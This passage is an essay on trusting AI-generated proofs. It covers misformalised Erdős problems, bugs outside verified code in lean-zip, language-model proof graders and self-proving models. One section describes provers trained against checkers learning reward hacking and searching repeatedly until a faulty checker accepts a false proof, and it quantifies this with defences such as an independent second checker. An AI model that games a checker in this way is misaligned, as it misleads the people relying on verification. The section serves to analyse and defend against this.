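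The other 50 answers were valid proofs of a different statement, often a trivial one. Usually the agent had read a technical term in a legitimate but unintended sense, because nobody had given it the website's conventions. In one case Erdős himself had misstated the problem, leaving out a condition on the size of a graph in a 1995 paper. So a proof can miss the intended meaning even when no formal language is involved, and writing these 50 answers in Lean would not have revealed that they answered the wrong questions.

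It can also be hard to say which question is the right one. In November 2025 Harmonic's AI system, Aristotle, proved a Lean version of Erdős problem 124. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a forum thread that Nguyễn (2025) started, Bloom said that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem and that Aristotle had solved the easier one, which appears in two problem collections from 1997. He speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version in those collections too and miswritten it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the Lean version a misformalisation. That seems too strong if Erdős meant to ask the easier question, but nobody can now find out what he had in mind.

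People were still settling the meaning of Erdős problem 728 while proofs were coming in. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the wording on the website was vague. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle had proved one version of the problem. Forum participants worked out which version Erdős had probably intended. On 5 January, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to that version, and the problem now counts as solved.

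A project can also report a success that covers less than its goal. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, examined a campaign to find a faster way of multiplying whole numbers. Five of its ten parts were labelled "Proved", but only three of these established the full claim. The other two covered special cases with fixed constants. In a separate session on one of the campaign's open targets, an AI system produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted but made no progress on the target.

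### Programs and the machines that run them

When people verify software, they usually want to know how a running program will behave. The theorem they prove is about a mathematical description of the program. Even if the theorem means what its author intended, it can be true of the description while the running program behaves differently.

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program for compressing files, and proved theorems about it in Lean. One of the main theorems is that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original data back. This theorem would also hold for a program that never changed the data. It does not cover what happens when someone decompresses a damaged or malicious file.

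*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an attempt to break lean-zip. The author removed all theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not know the code was verified, and had it search for faults. Claude ran the program more than 105 million times on automatically generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere.

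- **The archive reader.** Nobody had proved anything about the part of lean-zip that opens archive files. It believed whatever size a file claimed for its contents, so a 156-byte file that claimed to contain an enormous amount of data made the program run out of memory and crash.
- **Lean's runtime.** This is supporting code, written in C++, that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, it reserved 24 + n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The program would then try to read a huge amount of data into a space of 23 bytes.

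The search found nothing wrong in the part that the proofs covered, which is good evidence for verification. But a user who had heard only that lean-zip was "verified" could not have known that the archive reader was unverified. The runtime fault also affected every version of Lean at the time.

A similar problem arises with theorems about neural networks, because they often treat the network as a function on real numbers, while computers round. For example, a tiny network might add 10¹⁶ to its input x, replace the result with 0 if it is negative, subtract 10¹⁶, and sound an alarm if the output is greater than 0.5. For real numbers, the output is x whenever x is at least 0, so we can prove that the alarm sounds for every x of 1 or more. But in standard 64-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just above 10¹⁶ are 2 apart. The computer rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 down to 10¹⁶, so for x = 1 the output is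 0 and the alarm does not sound.

I chose these numbers to make the error large. Rounding errors in real networks are usually tiny and matter mainly for inputs close to the point where the network's answer changes. One can instead prove theorems about rounded arithmetic, but relying on them still means assuming that the hardware follows the rounding rules, that the operator has loaded the right network, and that the sensors supply inputs the theorem covers.

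### Proof-based safety guarantees

In "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues argued that developers should aim for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. Their proposal has three components: a model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The main attraction is that a proof covers every situation the model allows, while tests cover only the situations somebody tried.

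The world may not behave like the model. A fault in something the model leaves out, as with Lean's runtime, can cause harm without contradicting the proof. The specification may also be wrong, and "nobody comes to harm" is much harder to define than correct decompression. A defender of the proposal can answer that these assumptions are at least written down, so others can examine and improve them, whereas a developer who relies on tests may never state theirs.

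Later work shows how to make such assumptions easier to find. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* proves that, in certain games, players who use a special commitment procedure do best by declaring that they will cooperate. The proof makes one assumption about the outside world, that a declaration reflects what the player intends. The Lean code states this assumption in one named place, with an example that satisfies it and another that does not, which shows that the assumption is neither impossible nor trivial. Whether any actual player satisfies it is still an empirical question.

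The case for guarantees seems strongest when people have designed both the system and its environment, as with software that runs on a known computer. It is much weaker when the model has to predict how people will behave.

### Whether people can just read the statement

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, gives the best reply to worries about misformalisation. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is very long, but its statement is short: if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. If Lean checks the proof, a person only has to check that the Lean statement matches this sentence. Miranda admits that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof, but argues that checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof. Miranda sees this as a way for people to oversee AI systems whose arguments are too long or difficult to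 follow.

This is convincing for Fermat's Last Theorem, which uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. But many other short statements depend on long definitions. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, for instance, is that two quantities attached to certain curves are equal. In the thread about problem 124, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard pointed out that Lean's main library did not yet define either quantity. A reader of a Lean version would have to check both definitions, and the definitions those depend on.

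People also make mistakes with short statements. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming tasks, each with a formal specification written by a person. They found errors in 80 of the specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. For another 13 tasks, the English description allowed a second reasonable reading. An earlier study using automated tests had flagged only 18 tasks.

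CLEVER compares an AI system's specification with the human one by requiring a proof that the two are equivalent. Sosso and colleagues note that this fails if nothing can satisfy either specification, because the two are then equivalent even if they were intended to describe different things.

Judging somebody else's translation is no easier. *Fyan* (2026) rechecked 300 Lean statements that already had labels for whether they matched their originals. The recheck changed 56 labels from "consistent" to "inconsistent", partly because it applied a stricter standard, and none the other way. Even experts on misformalisation can make mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from linear algebra in which the Lean version omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, and they say the result needs it. But the result holds in every vector space, given the axiom of choice,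 which is one of Lean's standard axioms, so the Lean statement is true and more general than the textbook's.

The reply works better when many people have examined the statement before anyone has a proof. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion that Rute (2025) started, the mathematician Timothy Chow distinguished well-known conjectures from the lemmas in a new preprint. Experts can agree in advance on a Lean version of a famous conjecture, but an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that an unfamiliar lemma matches its Lean version, even if the author is honest and helpful. Fixing the statement in advance also stops the author of a proof from adjusting the statement to fit the proof.

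This has already worked for some major results. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials, they could confirm it against a statement already in *Formal Conjectures*. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, also used a statement from the collection, with minor technical changes. But readers still need to know what that statement covers. The result is limited to fluids with an external force acting on them, as *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) notes. Someone who hears only that AI has solved "the Navier–Stokes problem" may think it covers fluids without one.

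Besides reading the statements, contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have added 2,144 small test statements, most of them with proofs, to confirm that definitions behave as expected. A test that 1 + x has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition of such polynomials. Contributors also run AI provers on the whole collection, because an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof often means that a statement was formalised incorrectly. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) used one such prover to solve nine open Erdős problems, so the same method can find both misformalisations and new theorems.

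### Recognising a proof of something one understands

Dummett's thesis that we can always recognise a proof applies only to people who understand the statement. Someone who takes the theorem about p = 4 to be about all primes greater than 2 has misunderstood it, so their failure to notice anything wrong does not refute the thesis. Users of a proof checker must therefore understand the formal statement themselves. If a user knows the claim only in English and the program checks only the formal sentence, neither has recognised a proof of the claim.

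Dummett's view that understanding must show in how a person uses words suggests a way to find such mistakes. If a mathematician counts 1 + x among the polynomials with odd coefficients and Lean's definition excludes it, the definition doesn't match the mathematician's use of the phrase. The tests in *Formal Conjectures* check for such mismatches, but they cover only a few cases and can miss some.

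For example, an early Lean definition of polynomial growth in the collection was wrong. Polynomial growth is a property of some groups. A group is a set of moves that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. It has polynomial growth if, for some fixed C and d and every n from 1 up, one can reach at most C × nᵈ different results in n or fewer basic moves. The Lean definition also required this for n = 0. With no moves, one can reach one result, the starting point, but C × 0ᵈ is 0 unless d is 0. So only finite groups met the definition. A test on the rotations of a cube would have passed, because there are only 24 of them. To find the mistake, someone had to try an infinite group, such as the whole numbers under addition.

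## Proofs produced or judged by learned systems

Language models now write many of the derivations that people give to proof checkers. A language model is a learned system, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. It can write a derivation for a fixed checker, such as Lean's kernel, to test, or it can itself judge whether someone's argument is a proof. Acceptance by a learned judge is much weaker evidence than acceptance by a fixed checker. But even with a fixed checker, it matters how the system arrived at the derivation.

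### Why the source of a derivation should not matter

Suppose a famous mathematician submits a file to Lean, and someone else submits an identical file made by a program that combined symbols at random until something compiled. Lean's kernel checks only the file, so the result is the same for both. Whether the file contains a derivation does not depend on who wrote it, so a reader who trusts the kernel and the logic needs no opinion about the author.

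Freer and Subramanian compare a Lean proof to a certificate in cryptography, which one party produces and another can check without trusting the producer. In a talk in May 2026, de Moura told his audience that they did not need to trust him or his automation, only the small kernel.

On this view, an unreliable author only adds to the number of derivations that must be checked. If a system writes 999 bad derivations for every good one and the kernel rejects all 999, the one it accepts is as good as any other proof. A human referee, by contrast, would tire long before finishing a thousand papers from an unreliable author, and would probably read the last one less carefully than the first.

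For a long time the argument had little practical use because derivations took so long to write. In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a working week. The blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* applies this estimate to OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations. If a page of research takes twenty times as long as a page of a textbook, the paper would take 132,800 hours. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified the paper's proof in 17 hours.

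OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a model that found the arguments for ten results and later formalised each of them in Lean. Using the same model for both tasks does no harm, because Lean's kernel, not the model, checked the proofs. As SiliconANGLE (2026) noted, a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem.

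### What OpenAI's Lean proofs cover

In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that every smooth space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same as it. The four-dimensional sphere is the counterpart, in five-dimensional space, of the surface of a ball. Two spaces have the same topology if a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches their points one to one. They are smoothly the same if some such map is also smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³, which is smooth and has a continuous inverse, but the inverse is infinitely steep at 0 and so is not smooth there.

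The theorem in Lean is the negation of this conjecture. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) explains that OpenAI's model adapted the statement from one in Lean's main library, and that a single counterexample is enough to prove it. The model's six papers make further claims, for instance that there are infinitely many such counterexamples. The Lean theorem does not cover this claim, and specialists have only begun to examine the papers.

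The lead paper and the Lean proof also use different arguments. The paper distinguishes the new spaces from the ordinary sphere using a method based on Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory. The Lean proof instead counts monopoles, which are solutions of certain equations from physics. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was delighted that the paper follows a programme she had helped to develop. But the paper's argument has no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!", she joked, and she has started a public project to write one. The theorem does not depend on that project, since the monopole proof is enough to establish it.

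OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication also has a Lean proof that covers part of the paper. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power ω such that one can multiply two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) in about n^ω arithmetic operations. The method taught in schools takes about n³ operations, and many researchers expected ω to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI's model proved that ω is exactly 9/4.

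Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the formal statement. It considers programs that add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one unit, and requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly. The theorem is that the exponent for such programs is 9/4 over every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

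The paper also allows programs to divide, and it gives a bound for each size of matrix. For every n ≥ 2, a program needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 256 for n = 16. The Lean theorem covers neither division nor bounds for specific sizes. Leaving out division makes little difference to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change it over infinite fields. But the figure of 256 is supported by the paper, not by the Lean theorem.

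*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports an independent rebuild of the 257,771-line proof. Both the official kernel and Nanoda accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms. By contrast, Maier reports that in October OpenAI had to withdraw three algebraic geometry papers because of a sign error. None of them had a Lean proof, so readers had to consider how reliable their author was.

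### Searching for whatever the checker accepts

The source of a file cannot change whether it contains a derivation, but it can change how likely an accepted file is to contain one. Similarly, a forger who practises on a bank's scanner will eventually produce a cheque that passes. The scanner may make very few mistakes with ordinary customers' cheques, but that is little evidence that the forger's cheque is genuine.

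Developers often train AI provers by rewarding them when a checker accepts their proofs. This reinforces anything that leads to acceptance, including ways of exploiting faults in the checker. Lukas Helff and colleagues, cited in *Eureka* (2026), report that training language models against automatic verifiers can lead to reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing the task. Freer and Subramanian say that Lean's comparator tool is meant to catch, among other things, code "optimized merely to compile".

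A system can also keep trying until the checker accepts something. Suppose a statement is false, each attempt has a probability q of getting past the checker, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of n attempts gets past is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 0.01, this comes to about 0.87 for 200 attempts. Now suppose we think at first that the statement is as likely to be true as false, and that the system would get a proof accepted with probability 0.3 if it were true. By Bayes' rule, once we hear that the checker has accepted a proof, the probability that the statement is true is

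(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.87),

or about 0.26. Acceptance has made the statement less likely to be true. Someone who knew about the 1% error rate but not about the 200 attempts would use 0.01 in place of 0.87 and arrive at 0.97. The result depends heavily on q:

| Chance that one bad attempt passes | Chance that a false statement passes within 200 attempts | Belief after acceptance |
|---|---|---|
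| 1 in 100 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0002 | above 0.999 |

If the figure stays at 0.3 and the error rate is 1 in 100, acceptance becomes evidence against the statement at 36 attempts.

The result of 0.26 depends on false statements getting past the checker more easily than true ones. This might happen with a judge that rates a slick argument for a false claim above a clumsy argument for a true one. But a soundness error in a kernel lets through bad proofs of any statement, true or false. If the system can exploit the same error when the statement is true, the chance that a true statement is accepted rises from 0.3 to 1 − 0.7 × 0.13, or about 0.91, and belief after acceptance is about 0.51. Acceptance is then almost no evidence for the statement, but it does not count against it.

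Attempts to prove the same statement may also not be independent. Suppose the checker always accepts bad proofs of one false statement in a hundred and never accepts bad proofs of the others. For a random false statement, the probability that a single attempt passes is 0.01, and the probability that at least one of 200 attempts passes is also 0.01. The error rate for single attempts is therefore not enough to determine how likely a long search is to find a bad proof that the checker accepts.

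An error rate measured on proofs written in good faith can also understate the risk. The last row of the table reasonably reflects what happens when mathematicians formalise their own work, but a system that looks for faults may find files like the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

One defence is to keep a second checker out of the search. Suppose a system makes 200 attempts against the first checker, and we then run the second checker once on the accepted file. If the second checker also has an error rate of 0.01, makes its mistakes independently and accepts all correct derivations, the probability that a false statement is accepted falls from 0.87 to 0.0087. Belief in the statement after both checkers accept it is about 0.97. This works only if the system has not also searched against the second checker, and because Nanoda is public, nothing prevents the system from doing so.

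People can also look for evidence outside the checker. Go Check Yourself searched the 1,931 Lean files that came with the four-sphere proof for unproved steps, extra axioms and the use of compiled code, and found none. For matrix multiplication, Maier reports that Rafael Pass independently proved that the exponent is at most 9/4 over the complex numbers, and that three other mathematicians extended this bound to every field. A fault in Lean could not have misled them, because they used their own arguments. These results are upper bounds, so they do not support the claim that no faster method exists.

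### How often language models misjudge proofs

Most mathematical arguments, including students' homework and first drafts of papers, are never run through a proof checker, and grading them by hand is slow. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours on evaluations. Researchers therefore increasingly have language models grade written proofs. Such a grader always returns a verdict, but it doesn't apply a fixed definition of a correct proof, so we have to compare its verdicts with those of experts.

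An automatic grader's average scores can be very accurate even when its grades for individual proofs are less reliable. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on olympiad-style problems. Their average grades for 14 AI models had correlations of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But the paper recommends keeping human checks for individual results, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. In *GTBench* (2026), a language model judged 82% of GPT-5's graph theory proofs correct, and human experts judged 81% correct. But the model's agreement with individual experts on each proof was mostly moderate.

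For someone deciding what to believe, accepting a bad proof matters more than rejecting a good one. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), a language model voted eight times on each proof, and human readers rechecked 600 of the proofs. When all eight votes were in favour, the readers rejected 8.7% of the proofs and found a substantive error in 7.5%. When one vote was against, they found a substantive error in 30.2%.

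To apply the calculation about repeated attempts, we need the chance that a bad proof passes. About 42% of all proofs passed unanimously, and the readers then rejected some of these, amounting to about 3.7% of all proofs. The readers rejected about 52% of proofs overall, so roughly 7% of the bad proofs had passed. At that rate, ten independent attempts would get a bad proof accepted about half the time, and fifty about 97% of the time. The 7% rate could be different for false statements, since most textbook statements are true.

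Several votes from one model probably catch fewer errors than the same number of independent votes would. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) ranks AI systems by their proofs in theoretical computer science and counts a proof as correct if at least three of four calls to Gemini 3.1 Flash approve it. If each call wrongly approved one bad proof in ten, and the calls were independent, at least three would approve a bad proof about once in 270 cases. But when one call misses a mistake, the others may tend to miss it too, because they use the same model. The 7.5% of errors that got through eight favourable votes suggest that this happens.

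*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that models were worse at rejecting invalid proofs than at accepting valid ones. When models also had to explain correctly what was wrong and where, the best one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored only 55.8 out of 100 on the invalid proofs. Models sometimes rejected an invalid proof for the wrong reason, which would count as a success if only the verdict were scored.

Some disagreements between AI judges and human graders reflect different standards. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a panel of three AI judges disagreed with the human grader on 121 of 1,000 proofs. The panel passed 45 proofs that the human had failed, 32 of which the human had graded 4 or 5 out of 7. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round such proofs up to a pass or down to 1 or less. GPT-5.5 then reviewed a sample of 40 disagreements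 without knowing which verdict was the human's, and agreed with the human in 22 of them.

Other results are more encouraging. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), an author reviewed ten proofs that a learned verifier had accepted and found all ten correct. The sample is small, and even if one accepted proof in ten were wrong, ten correct proofs in a row would occur about 35% of the time. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), the model was often right that a student had made a mistake, but it marked the mistake more harshly than the teaching assistants did. It also marked some solutions down because they differed from the instructor's. A strict grader is safer for someone deciding whether to believe a proof's conclusion.

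### Models that prove their answers to a fixed verifier

Measured error rates apply only to proofs like those in the sample. To get a stronger guarantee, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed self-proving models in "Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" (2024). These models give an answer and then try to convince a verifier that it is correct. The verifier is a fixed program that people designed, so only the model is learned.

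In the simplest cases, the model supplies a few extra numbers with its answer, and the verifier only has to do arithmetic to check it. Suppose the model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. It can also output the equations 84 = 14 × 6, 30 = 5 × 6 and 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The first two show that 6 divides both numbers. The third shows that any number that divides both also divides 6, so no common divisor is larger.

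In harder cases, the verifier asks questions that depend on random choices. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines. Two graphs have the same structure if relabelling the points of one gives the other. Suppose a model outputs the claim that graphs G and H differ in structure. A well-known protocol tests this claim as follows.

1. The verifier secretly picks G or H at random, relabels its points at random, and sends the result to the model.
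2. The model has to say which graph it came from.
3. They repeat this 24 times, and the verifier accepts the claim if every answer is right.

If the graphs differ in structure, a capable enough model can always tell which one the verifier picked. If they have the same structure, the relabelled graph carries no information about which one it came from, so any strategy is right half the time. The probability of 24 right answers is then 2⁻²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million.

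This probability is the protocol's soundness error. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026), which uses such protocols to test AI agents, defines soundness error as the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, even if the prover chooses its strategy to deceive. The completeness error is the chance that the verifier rejects an honest proof of a true claim. The paper includes six families of harder tasks, each with a soundness error below 2⁻²³, or about 1 in 8 million.

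The soundness bound holds for every strategy, so it applies however the developers trained the model. It can even be safe to reward the model for acceptance, which caused trouble with other checkers. Repeated attempts still raise the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, but we can calculate by how much. With a soundness error of 2⁻²³ and new random choices each time, 200 attempts at a false claim succeed with a probability of at most about 1 in 42,000. For a million attempts, the limit is about 12%. In the graph protocol, ten more rounds would make each of these limits about a thousand times smaller.

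The bound does not guarantee that the model will convince the verifier when its answer is correct. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains, success in self-proving models is an average over some range of inputs. A model that succeeds on 95% of typical inputs might fail on every input of an unusual kind. But the user would see the verifier reject those answers, so this failure is less dangerous than a false acceptance.

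The bound also assumes that the verifier program works as designed and that the prover cannot predict its random choices. In the graph protocol, a model that knew which graph the verifier had picked would pass every round, whether or not the graphs differed. Somebody has to design a suitable verifier for each kind of question. Nobody has one that accepts ordinary mathematical prose and guarantees a bound on its errors, so self-proving models do not replace graders of written proofs.

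Other researchers use learned verifiers, which *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts with the approach of Amit and colleagues. In the prover-verifier games that *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) studies, a trained verifier estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Training aims to make the verifier sound, but no theorem guarantees that it will be. *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that a language model may miss a flawed argument when a question is near the limit of its competence. The paper therefore measures how well its conversations separate reliable answers from unreliable ones, without claiming a formal guarantee. This approach covers more questions, but it again requires measuring error rates.

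### Whether a learned system can recognise a proof

Dummett did not think that mechanical calculation with signs amounts to recognising a proof. This view is harder to apply to learned systems than to proof checkers, because learned systems work with ordinary mathematical language, point out where an argument fails and reply to objections.

One can argue from Dummett's premises that learned systems do recognise proofs. He held that understanding must be able to show in what a speaker does. Someone who could find an argument that solves an open problem and then translate it into Lean would have shown that they understood the problem, and OpenAI's model did both ten times. If we say that the same behaviour shows understanding in a person but not in a model, we are appealing to something beyond use, which Dummett's argument against the realist does not allow.

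The same standard can also count against learned systems. A model that rejects a flawed proof for the wrong reason has given the right verdict without finding the fault. One that gives a student lower marks for not following the instructor's solution may be comparing texts instead of following the reasoning. But people do both too, and Dummett required only a general ability that others can correct. Models of mid-2026 seem to have this ability to some extent, though they are less reliable judges of proofs than their own impressive proofs might suggest.

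Restall raises a different objection, based on what it is to assert something. He argues that a calculator does not literally count and that a proof assistant does not assert anything. We take a calculator to be doing arithmetic because we can translate its output into our existing practice of counting. On one account of assertion that he discusses, a speaker who asserts something entitles others to ask for a justification, and to repeat the claim and refer anyone who questions it back to the speaker. A proof assistant can help a person provide the justification, but the person is still the one obliged to provide it.

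Unlike Lean, a language model will offer a justification when asked for one, though it is less clear that it has any obligation to do so. When the three papers in algebraic geometry turned out to contain an error, OpenAI, rather than the model that had written them, withdrew them. This suggests that, at present, companies and people are responsible for what models produce. But recognition doesn't require responsibility, since a child can recognise that an argument is wrong even if nobody holds the child responsible for that judgement.

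Dummett's thesis does not require someone who recognises a proof to have an overall idea of why it works, because the thesis is about people who understand the statement. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked others to formalise a theorem of his whose proof he still slightly doubted. De Moura says that Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof "without fully understanding it". The team could still see that each step was right. If that is enough for people to recognise a proof, it should be enough for a model.

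On Dummett's view of understanding, the case for learned systems therefore seems at least as strong as the case against. But this does not help a user much in deciding what to believe. For Martin-Löf, a judgement is evident to a particular person, so even if a model has recognised a proof, its user has not. The user has only the model's output and has to ask how often similar models are right.

### The complaint that mathematicians are losing understanding

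In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They said that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous open problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that mathematicians want solutions mainly for the understanding that comes with them, and that a company can now produce a solution without that understanding.

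The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had a similar concern. In "STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies", the programme committee wrote that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the conference's experimental rules, authors can submit at most five papers, which are public and carry their names, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI. An author with a correct Lean proof would still have to make the video, even though a video does not show that a theorem is true.

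Someone can become convinced that a statement is true without understanding why. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes protocols by which you could convince experts that you have a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem. They would become "statistically certain" but learn nothing about your proof except a limit on its length. Similarly, the verifier in the graph protocol learns that the two graphs differ, but not how.

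OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication is a less extreme case. On the way to its main result, the model proved that a certain kind of network needs more than a fixed amount of work per bit of input to tell whether all the items in a list are different. The same follows for circuits built from logic gates such as AND and OR. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that this settled a question from the 1970s and that nobody at OpenAI had noticed before two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, drew attention to it. By then the result had been in a public paper for ten days, and Lean had accepted a proof of the part about networks.

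The step from networks to circuits was only in the paper's prose, so Go Check Yourself proved it in Lean. It also proved that circuits for the task exist, so the bound is not vacuously true. A checker could confirm both statements once somebody had thought of them, but Zamir and Williams had to understand the paper to see that the first was worth stating.

Mathematicians are doing similar work on the faster matrix multiplication method that OpenAI published in October. Three and a half weeks later, Shpilka (2026) set out to explain it in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Maier reports that Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam also showed that this kind of argument cannot give an exponent below 9/4. Their result explains why the method stops at 9/4, which someone would not learn just from knowing that the method works.

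Miranda thinks people can safely give up some of this understanding. He reports a colleague's worry about students who are sure they have found something but cannot explain why. He replies that they need to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, but can leave the proof to the checker. That is good advice for someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true. Tao and his colleagues could accept this and still object that someone who follows the advice may have no idea why the theorem is true.

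When a theorem has no Lean proof, an author's understanding of the argument is also evidence that the theorem is true. An author who can explain an argument has probably gone through it and had a chance to notice a sign error. The STOC video rule could therefore make a wrong result somewhat less likely, even though it exists for another reason. If several independent checkers have accepted a theorem, an explanation adds much less to our confidence, and most people who want one are trying to learn why the theorem holds.
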